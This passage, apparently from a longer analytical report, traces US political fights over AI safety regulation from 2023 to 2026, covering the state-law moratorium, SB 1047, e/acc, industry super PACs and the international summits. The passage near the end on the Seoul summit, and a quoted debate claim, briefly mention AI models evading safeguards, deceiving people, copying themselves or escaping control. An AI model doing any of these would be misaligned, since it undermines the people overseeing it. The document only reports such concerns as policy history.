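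Republican interest extended beyond Maloy. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee with the main responsibility for the FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on one modest requirement, that frontier developers publish and follow safety frameworks.

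### Did working through Biden make safety a Democratic cause?

Some AI safety advocates think their side made a mistake in 2023 by taking technical proposals to the Democrats in power and getting an executive order. Because the order needed no Republican votes, it had no Republican sponsors to defend it later. Safety advocates did have some influence on the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, had helped draft it. It is less clear that this turned Republicans against AI safety.

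A rival explanation is that Republicans opposed Biden's whole program and AI policy was merely part of it. The way Trump repealed Biden's AI order supports this. He revoked it in Order 14148, along with a long list of Biden's other actions on subjects such as climate, Covid and racial equity. A note to the US Code on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists the AI order as section 2(ggg), which is the 59th of 78 items.

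But general hostility to Biden can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans had singled out his AI order. Their 2024 platform mentioned it despite being only 16 pages long, and Trump replaced it within three days of taking office. Both the platform and the replacement order objected to regulation and left-wing ideas, but neither objected to testing models for dangerous abilities.

The later actions of Trump's officials are better evidence of their views than their statements. They could have closed the institute if Biden's support had discredited safety testing, but they renamed it and kept it testing. When Mythos worried them, they asked companies for early access to models, and three House Republicans sponsored a bill with emergency powers that Biden's order had lacked. Republican opposition to safety measures was therefore real but fairly shallow, and most of it seems to have come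 from dislike of regulation and of Biden.

AI safety's association with the left still did damage. For more than sixteen months, between the repeal and Trump's order of June 2026, no federal rule required companies to report their largest training runs. The word "safety" disappeared from the institute's name, and Republican staff and officeholders had a reason to avoid a cause that their president had described as left-wing.

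Waiting for a bipartisan law would probably not have worked better, because Congress passed none of the bipartisan bills that advocates could have waited for. The reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, but the institute Biden's officials created still existed when Trump's officials needed someone to test models. A narrower order might have kept that gain with less political backlash. Civil rights groups had good reasons to want action on biased AI, but the White House could have addressed it in a separate order. Republicans would then have found it harder to describe tests for biological weapons as a left-wing idea.

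## Why did part of the American right oppose the AI industry?

Dislike of regulation explains much, but not all, of what Republicans did about AI. In 2025 Republican governors, legislators and activists fought their own party's leaders to keep state AI laws in force, and beat them twice in Congress. Trump and his advisers then tried other ways, with more success.

### Growth and China, or children, work and faith

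The tech right objects to state AI laws mainly because companies might have to follow 50 sets of rules. Trump said that if investors needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Sacks had warned a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Opponents of state laws also worry about China. The chairman of Students for Trump, who also worked for an AI startup, accused Democratic states of "handing our future to Communist China", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

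Their conservative opponents mostly shared the goal of beating China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told AP that the two sides disagreed only about how to do it.

Many of these opponents already distrusted large technology companies, which they accuse of stifling speech on social media during the Covid pandemic and around elections. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, called this hostility "the differentiating factor" in the 2025 fight. Thierer was on the losing side, so he had some reason to blame animosity rather than the merits, but the winners expressed the same hostility. The activist Mike Davis, for example, told listeners to Steve Bannon's show that Congress was about to grant an "AI amnesty" to monopolists.

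Other conservatives were concerned about families. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's main adviser on AI represented an industry at odds with Trump's voters. Toscano thought Trump should listen instead to the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers. The American Conservative observes that jobs are an uncomfortable subject for Republicans and that conservative AI skeptics tend to have vague ideas about them.

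Some of the religious suspicion is about the people building AI. Salon (2025) reported that right-wing critics often cite Elon Musk's 2014 remark that with AI "we are summoning the demon". They also point to a profile picture in which Musk wore armor with the sigil of Baphomet, a goat-headed figure associated with devil worship.

### The ten-year moratorium

Thierer had suggested a pause on state AI laws in a 2024 paper. He borrowed the idea from a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet transactions, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. On a Sunday night in May 2025, a House committee released text for Trump's tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. So few people noticed it that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

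In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz led the effort to keep the AI provision in Trump's tax bill, with support from Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The provision was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

The opponents had little in common. More than 140 civil society groups opposed the moratorium, and so did the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-right Republicans, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. These were the main reasons that some of the opponents gave:

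| Opponents | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | To keep state laws on copyright, the use of people's likenesses, and disclosure by chatbots |
| 40 state attorneys general | To keep state laws against "known harms" |
| Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn | Protection for children, creators and conservatives, with federal laws in place before any preemption |
| Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene | To preserve states' rights |
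| Steve Bannon and Mike Davis | To deny large technology companies a favor |
| Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell | To keep state consumer protection laws while Congress worked on a national framework |
| AI safety advocates | To prevent a ban on state rules without a strong federal alternative |

Greene told reporters she would not vote for any bill that "destroys federalism", The Daily Signal reported. The governors, quoted in AlterNet's *'We cannot support'*, cited laws that Arkansas and Utah had already written. Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Transformer that the moratorium would undo a law she had just helped pass to protect children.

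According to Inside Privacy, Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a deal that would have kept the moratorium but shortened it to five years and exempted certain state laws. She soon abandoned the deal, warning that it could weaken protections for children and creators, and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers had initially backed the provision. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it, four Republicans were enough to remove it, and once it was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to defend it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Republicans also didn't have to defy Trump. Davis had texted him to recommend neutrality, and Trump never commented specifically on the moratorium, according to Axios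 (2025).

### A defense bill and an executive order

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other Republicans tried again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, by adding preemption to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time Trump endorsed the idea. The opponents again came from both parties, and UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Florida's Governor Ron DeSantis alongside California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

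In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that preemption's failure made Trump look as if he did not control his party. However, a defense bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so the defeat doesn't show how many Republicans would have resisted him.

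Trump's alternative was an executive order. A draft had leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress tried to act, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on December 11. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies could consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. To reassure conservatives, Sacks said the administration would not oppose "kid safety" measures.

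An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal efforts that included a legislative framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but no statute. Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado, the only state the order named. It replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

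In Congress, supporters of preemption had to keep lowering their demands. The moratorium proposed in May 2025 would have lasted ten years, and Blackburn's compromise shortened it to five. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, the revised FRONTIER Act would have overridden only state laws weaker than the federal law.

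### Utah and Florida

Republican-led Utah was the first state the White House directly pressured over a pending AI bill. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected employees who reported dangers. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable". According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had already spoken with Fiefia several times without offering changes that would make the bill acceptable.

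Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader in Utah's House had the bill set aside, and it never received a final vote. The policy director of a Utah child-safety group told Axios that the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). A commentary in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave child-safety laws alone. The memo gave no reasons, so it is unclear which part of the bill was the problem. Axios noted that the bill resembled a California transparency law that Sacks had criticized.

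Meanwhile, Utah's legislature advanced other bills on chatbots and deepfakes. Republican leaders there were unwilling to regulate how companies develop the technology, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). Fiefia insisted that his bill did not do this, because it only called for companies to explain what they were doing.

In Florida, DeSantis spent months campaigning for an "AI Bill of Rights". One provision would have required parental consent for minors to open accounts with companion chatbots, which imitate emotional relationships. The state Senate passed the bill 35–2, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis’ artificial intelligence regulations stall in House*. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to take it up. He cited Trump's order and called the issue "bigger than just one state", the Miami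 Herald reported. The White House had contacted Perez about the bill, according to News From The States. At a special session in April 2026, the Senate passed it again and the House again declined to consider it. DeSantis said the House had caved to Big Tech.

Florida is a poor test of what Republicans think about AI, because Perez's House opposed most of what DeSantis wanted. It rejected his vaccine bill in the same session, and Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) noted that his power had collapsed since he lost to Trump in the 2024 primaries. In both states, a few legislative leaders kept the AI bill from a final vote, and no majority voted it down.

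### Leicht's argument about salience

In *The Devil You Know* (October 2025), Anton Leicht argues that the tech right has given Trump expertise, business connections and money, but very few voters. Religious conservatives can deliver votes in states that Republicans need, whereas software engineers are few and live mostly in California. In return for its help, the tech right therefore gets its way on subjects that no larger group in the coalition cares about, such as cryptocurrency. AI used to be one of them. As AI begins to affect jobs, children and electricity bills, groups that can deliver votes take an interest, and the tech right has to fight them or retreat.

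Leicht uses the same reasoning to explain why Sacks attacks effective altruists and safety advocates more than he attacks populists, who are often more hostile to technology. Safety advocates had no faction in the Republican Party to defend them. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or children in the same tone, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. If Leicht is right, some of the hostility toward safety advocates was not backlash, because Sacks had a reason to pick them as opponents whatever they did.

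The moratorium passed the House while few people were paying attention and collapsed after conservatives noticed it, which fits the theory well. The dispute over data centers fits too. Merica and Choi (2026) reported in *The unique Republican divide on data centers* that Republican voters had turned against having one built nearby, and that by July 2026 some conservative candidates had taken up the cause. In September a member of the Republican National Committee openly broke with Trump over the issue, according to *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026).

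But it's not clear that voters defeated the moratorium. Three months after the 99–1 vote, Leicht himself wrote that AI's salience was still too low for more than very vague polling. The people who cared in July 2025 were governors, activists and state legislators with laws to defend. They can stop a bill in Congress long before most voters have heard of it.

The tech right also won some well-publicized fights. Trump signed the December order over populists' objections, and in May 2026 he postponed his order on frontier models after tech leaders called him, although much of his MAGA base favored regulation, as Fortune (2026) reported. In these cases, as in Utah and Florida, one person or a few leaders could settle the matter. The tech right seems to do well when it has to persuade a few people and badly when it needs a majority of elected politicians to vote in public. High salience makes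 it harder to win such a vote but doesn't necessarily affect the tech right's ability to persuade a few people.

Leicht does not think safety advocates should celebrate the tech right's troubles. He expects that populists who understand the technology less well would replace the tech right and make worse policy. *Seductive Salience* also argues that public anger is good for blocking things but bad for writing precise laws. It cites the coalition against the moratorium, which began to split once the question became what to do instead.

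### How much of this is about catastrophe?

Most of the reasons conservatives gave in 2025 were unrelated to AI escaping human control or helping to build weapons. The governors wrote about copyright, likenesses and chatbots that don't identify themselves, and the attorneys general wrote about harms already known. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, which was closer to those concerns, but she usually talked about states' rights.

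The moratorium fight probably made conservatives seem less worried about catastrophe than they are. People defending state laws naturally talk about the harms those laws address, and in mid-2025 few state laws addressed catastrophic risk. When the subject is AI itself, some of the populist right sounds much like safety advocates. Bannon has described Musk, Altman and Amodei as horsemen of the apocalypse, and he signed the call to ban superintelligence. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Joe Allen used the language of immigration politics to describe loss of control. He told a hard-right audience that AI systems had "already broken out and invaded other companies" and, according to Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026), called them "algorithmic immigrants".

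Utah's HB 286 combined the two kinds of concern. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, a standard request of safety advocates, and ARI says the plans would have covered cybersecurity threats. On the House floor, though, Fiefia argued for the bill by telling the story of a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Some safety groups evidently think conservatives still need persuading. In July 2026 one of them, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards on the right (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

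Fear of catastrophe is real on the populist right, but it was a minor part of the opposition that defeated preemption. Safety advocates could therefore lose their allies to a deal that addresses those allies' other concerns. Blackburn would accept preemption only after Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written in early 2026, Leicht thought supporters of preemption would do best to attach it to a child-safety bill. Many Republicans who had opposed the moratorium would want credit for such a law, even if it stopped states from regulating frontier AI.

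## Did the advocates' successes create an organized opposition?

If Leicht is right, Sacks would have attacked AI safety advocates whatever they did, because no faction of the Republican Party would defend them. Sociologists who study countermovements, which are organized efforts to oppose or reverse another movement's gains, think a movement attracts one by succeeding. On their view, the advocates' own successes would have helped provoke the opposition.

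### Why success attracts opponents

The best-known version of the theory comes from *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*, a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. According to Simin Fadaee's summary in a chapter of *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014), opponents organize when the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. If a movement looks hopeless, people who dislike it have little reason to spend time or money on stopping it.

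Meyer and Staggenborg also thought opposition was more likely to last if its leaders could present the dispute as part of a larger conflict over values. A fight about freedom and progress might attract many more people than one about how AI companies document their tests.

Once a movement and its opposition both exist, each adapts to the other. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* describes how each side's tactics keep the other mobilized, even after defeats. Opponents also learn from a movement that collective action works, and they often copy its methods.

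These conditions are easy to meet. Almost any group that fights a law has something to lose and can point to the progress of the law's supporters. Knowing what opponents were doing before a movement began helps in judging whether the movement created them. In the climate case, *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) traces much of the opposition to organizations older than climate policy. The American Petroleum Institute began a $2 million public relations campaign in 1946. Ranching and mining interests fought federal land rules around 1980, and groups that grew out of that fight later opposed the Kyoto treaty. The paper also finds that money and ideology worked together, since many conservatives sincerely saw climate policy as a license for government to run the economy.

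### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online accelerationist movement whose name is a joke about effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the pause letter. (Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.)

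In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff argues from physics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up. In this account, that is why life spreads, and intelligence and capitalism are more elaborate ways of doing the same thing. Beff then borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary. Companies and technologies also compete, so Beff reasons that a society that allows more variety should improve faster, and concludes that governments should leave new technologies to the market because regulation reduces variety. One commenter replied that a doctor could use the same logic to let a cancer patient die, since decay is also natural. This is a good objection, because the notes give little reason to think that what the universe favors is good for people.

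The notes mention effective altruism only once, but its role looks larger in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a volunteer's transcript of an online conversation between e/acc's founders and Marc Andreessen. Beff recalled that the group had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and had picked the name to troll a popular movement. Another founder, bayeslord, had been alarmed by a paper in which, as he understood it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended global surveillance and a world government to prevent catastrophe. He feared that people like Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of effective altruism's largest donors, were gaining enough power to push politics in that direction. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

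E/acc passes the timing and citation tests for backlash, and it fits the theory's first condition. Effective altruists had not won any law restricting AI by May 2022, but their growing money and influence worried bayeslord. The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. Without effective altruism there would have been no e/acc by that name, but Beff said he had been working on some of the ideas all his life, and bayeslord thought the label spread because many people already held the beliefs. The rise of effective altruism seems to have given these people a name and a common enemy rather than new beliefs.

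### The warnings of 2023 and the OpenAI board

Safety advocates had more visible successes in 2023. After the pause letter in March, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement in May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A week later, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that compared believers in AI risk to a cult.

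Andreessen's essay satisfies two of the tests because it came after the warnings and attacked the people who made them. The warnings may have prompted him to write it, but they didn't change his mind. About three weeks before the pause letter, he was already saying in a conversation with e/acc's founders that society had to "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible" after fifty years of stagnation.

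In October 2023, Andreessen (2023) made the case more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He reasoned that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. Like other accelerationists, he argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He listed Beff and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his cause.

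Andreessen's list of enemy ideas begins with "existential risk" and also includes sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility and the precautionary principle, which he blames for the failure to build more nuclear power plants. This is what Meyer and Staggenborg meant by a larger conflict over values. A reader who had never heard of AI safety could join Andreessen's side because environmental rules irritate them. But most of the other ideas on the list did not come from AI safety advocates, so he would probably have written some manifesto even if the advocates had not existed. At most, the advocates explain why AI risk is so prominent in it.

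A month later, on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Both had ties to effective altruism, and many people in the industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed its leading company over imaginary dangers. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' "religion".

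Khosla's complaint passes the timing and citation tests, but he may have been mistaken about what the directors were doing. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. If that is correct, safety advocates were blamed for something they had not done as a movement. The anger was still real, and it's hard to see what besides the firing would have provoked it at that moment. Employees and investors who had ignored online arguments about AI risk had just seen their company, and their shares in it, come close to collapse.

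OpenAI's board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman on the day it fired Altman. Brockman resigned as the company's president in protest, then returned with Altman. Less than two years later, he helped fund the main political network opposing strict AI rules. His large financial stake in OpenAI would have been reason enough to do so, whether or not the crisis influenced him.

In December 2023, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support political candidates for the first time. He promised to judge them only on their attitude to technology. By then Biden had signed his AI order, so the firm had a government policy to oppose as well as a set of ideas. But the announcement also covered cryptocurrency, which had nothing to do with AI safety.

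### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first major American bill through which AI safety advocates sought, and nearly won, binding rules to prevent catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the extinction statement.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (the same threshold as in Biden's order) and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to pay for yearly outside audits, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect employees who raised concerns. The state could sue over "critical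 harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon built with a model's help, or infrastructure cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to criticism from Anthropic.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to prevent it |
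| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Developers who modify another company's model | No spending threshold | Covered only if they spent at least $10 million |

After these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI. Other critics were more worried about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Developers can't control what strangers do with a published model, so companies might stop publishing models that startups and universities depend on for fear of liability. The Stanford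 researcher Fei-Fei Li made this argument, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. The point about control is sound regardless of that connection, though the $100 million threshold meant that few developers would have faced the problem directly.

Some of the most influential opponents were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto it if it passed. Lofgren complained that it focused on hypothetical threats to human existence and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. San Francisco's Democratic mayor, London Breed, also opposed it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump a month earlier, supported the bill.

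The legislature, where Democrats held large majorities, passed the bill anyway. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* gives the votes as 32–1 in the Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), he thought its "stringent" requirements could burden California's leading AI companies. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," as The Hill quoted him. These two objections conflict, because a law that also covered small models would have burdened many more companies. The sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and noted that 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies were based in California (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing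 Advocates*, 2024).

Prominent Democrats led this fight, so opposition to AI safety was not simply a Republican position. Geography explains more than party does, since Pelosi, Lofgren, Khanna and Breed all represented parts of the San Francisco Bay Area, where the companies and many of their employees are. Countermovement theory also explains it, because a threatened group looks for allies among the people who can help it, and in California nearly all of those people are Democrats. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump for president in July 2024, and that September their firm was hoping for a veto from Governor Newsom, one of Trump's best-known critics.

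The bill's progress fits the theory's first condition, because Pelosi and the eight other members of Congress spoke out against it in August, after the Senate had passed it by a huge margin and shortly before the Assembly voted. The three tests are less informative about the opposition, because ordinary lobbying would pass all of them. People who oppose a bill do so after someone proposes it, give the bill as their reason, and would not have acted without it. A better question is whether SB 1047 left behind opponents who kept fighting when the advocates asked for less.

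Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) noted that Newsom had promised to work on other AI safety rules. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed a narrower bill from Wiener. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it had no shutdown requirement and created no new liability for catastrophes. Far fewer Democrats objected to this bill, so their problem seems to have been the details of SB 1047. But by the time Newsom signed the second bill, the investors had built an organization to fight state AI laws across the country.

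### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that campaign on issues, launched on August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to keep state AI laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The launch announcement, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed more than $100 million in commitments. The network's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. According to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, the policy chiefs of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had held talks before the launch.

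The founders built the network to work with both parties. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, runs a firm that has worked for most of the Republican leadership in Congress. The other, Josh Vlasto, was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Axios reported that the network endorsed three House Democrats in May 2026, all of whom had said that AI needed regulation. Its positions on regulation were nonetheless close to those of Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*.

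Moffatt and Vlasto described the network as "the counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Lonsdale, one of its backers, used the same word on his blog, where he called e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to the "degrowth and doomer movements". Both descriptions clearly present the opposition as a reaction to those who want to slow AI, and the timing fits that account.

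It is harder to show that the opposition would not have organized without the advocates' successes, because some of the same people had run a similar campaign before. The founders modeled Leading the Future on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to spend well over $100 million on the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to Fairshake, and Vlasto was its spokesman. Regulators' threat to its investments was enough to motivate the firm, even though no movement was warning that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction. Andreessen Horowitz would therefore probably have funded a campaign against AI rules as soon as such rules looked likely, whoever proposed them.

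Safety advocates were only one source of those rules, since most state AI laws in mid-2025 dealt with harms other than catastrophe. Still, they supplied some of the most demanding proposals. The network chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states. In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which would require frontier developers to have safety plans, and Wiener's second bill was advancing in California. The choice of New York and California suggests that the network was responding at least partly to safety advocates' success.

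Leading the Future probably should not count as a social movement under Fadaee's definition, which describes movements as less organized than formal institutions and dependent on many people acting together. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, so two people supplied about half of the first $50.8 million. E/acc, with its volunteers and memes, looks more like a movement but has far less money. Brulle and Aronczyk use "countermovement" for loosely coordinated networks that include both companies and activists, and the opposition to AI rules fits that broader meaning.

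Each side then copied the other. In October 2025 Leading the Future created Build American AI to run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The next month, safety advocates announced their own political network, Public First, which also planned to back candidates from both parties. Advocates who had mostly written papers and lobbied legislators were now raising money for elections, and they cited the industry's spending as a reason.

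### Money, belief or China?

Commercial interest is partly covered by countermovement theory, since a threat to someone's interests is one of the theory's three conditions. It is a rival explanation only if it can account for the opposition without the advocates' success. The strongest evidence that it can is Fairshake and the fight over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Industry groups and the Trump administration fought that law, although it was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and safety advocates had little to do with it. Strong opposition can therefore arise even where nobody has campaigned about extinction.

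Self-interest doesn't explain everyone's position, though. Anthropic also sells AI, and it ended up favoring SB 1047. A company may also support the general idea of regulation but oppose a particular bill, as OpenAI did. In May 2023, Altman told senators he supported licenses for the most powerful models. Fifteen months later, his company opposed SB 1047, which required no license but exposed it to lawsuits.

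Sincere belief is the best explanation of how e/acc began. Its founders were arguing about physics and progress at three or four in the morning with audiences of five or ten people, which suggests they weren't lobbying. Andreessen has also long been enthusiastic about technology, and the Manifesto defends nuclear power as warmly as AI. But Andreessen invests in what he believes in, and Verdon founded an AI hardware company, so it is difficult to separate their beliefs from their financial interests. Belief also doesn't explain why people who had thought for years that society was too cautious about technology didn't build a national campaign organization for AI until governments were seriously considering binding rules.

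**Fear of losing to China** explains less, at least about how the opposition started. Beff's 2022 notes mention the Chinese government only as an example of surveillance and central control. The Manifesto warns that technologically weak democracies will lose to "autocratic rivals", but only briefly, near the end of a long section on values. By 2025 the argument was far more prominent. The AI Innovation Council (2025), a group founded that July by a former Trump official, cited China's investments as a reason for its existence, and Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

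Chip exports are a useful test of the China argument. Someone whose main fear was a Chinese lead in AI should want to keep the best American chips out of China, but much of the tech right wants to sell them there. There are arguments for selling, such as that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but they also favor American business. Because fear of China so rarely leads these people to accept a restriction on the industry, it is probably not their main motive. The China argument matters more for recruiting allies, because members of Congress who own no AI shares can worry about China too.

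## Why did governments drop the language of safety at international AI summits?

While American investors organized against AI rules, governments around the world were also talking less about safety. In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, and by the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the word "safety" had disappeared from both the title and the declaration.

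The official texts show that governments began dropping the language of safety before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. His administration therefore did not start the change, although Vice President JD Vance later ridiculed AI safety in front of other leaders in Paris.

### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

| Summit | Endorsed by | Severe risks in the text | Main promises by governments |
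|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse, loss of control, "catastrophic" harm | Joint research on risks, national policies based on risk |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Work on risk thresholds, a network of safety institutes |
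| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | A platform for public-interest AI, studies of energy use and jobs |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments including those of the United States and China warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also worried about "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems doing things that people don't want. On the summit's second day, a smaller group agreed that working together on safety testing was important. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies in this group, but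 not China.

Ministers at the Seoul summit described catastrophic risks more specifically than the signatories at any other summit. Their statement, which appears with the other Seoul texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes models that might get around safeguards, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Companies promised in their own Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish plans for managing severe risks.

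The Paris statement contains no thresholds. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories praise the earlier summits in one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they mention in that paragraph is the risk to "information integrity". Elsewhere they discuss inequality, market concentration, energy and work, so they were still worried about AI, but about different harms.

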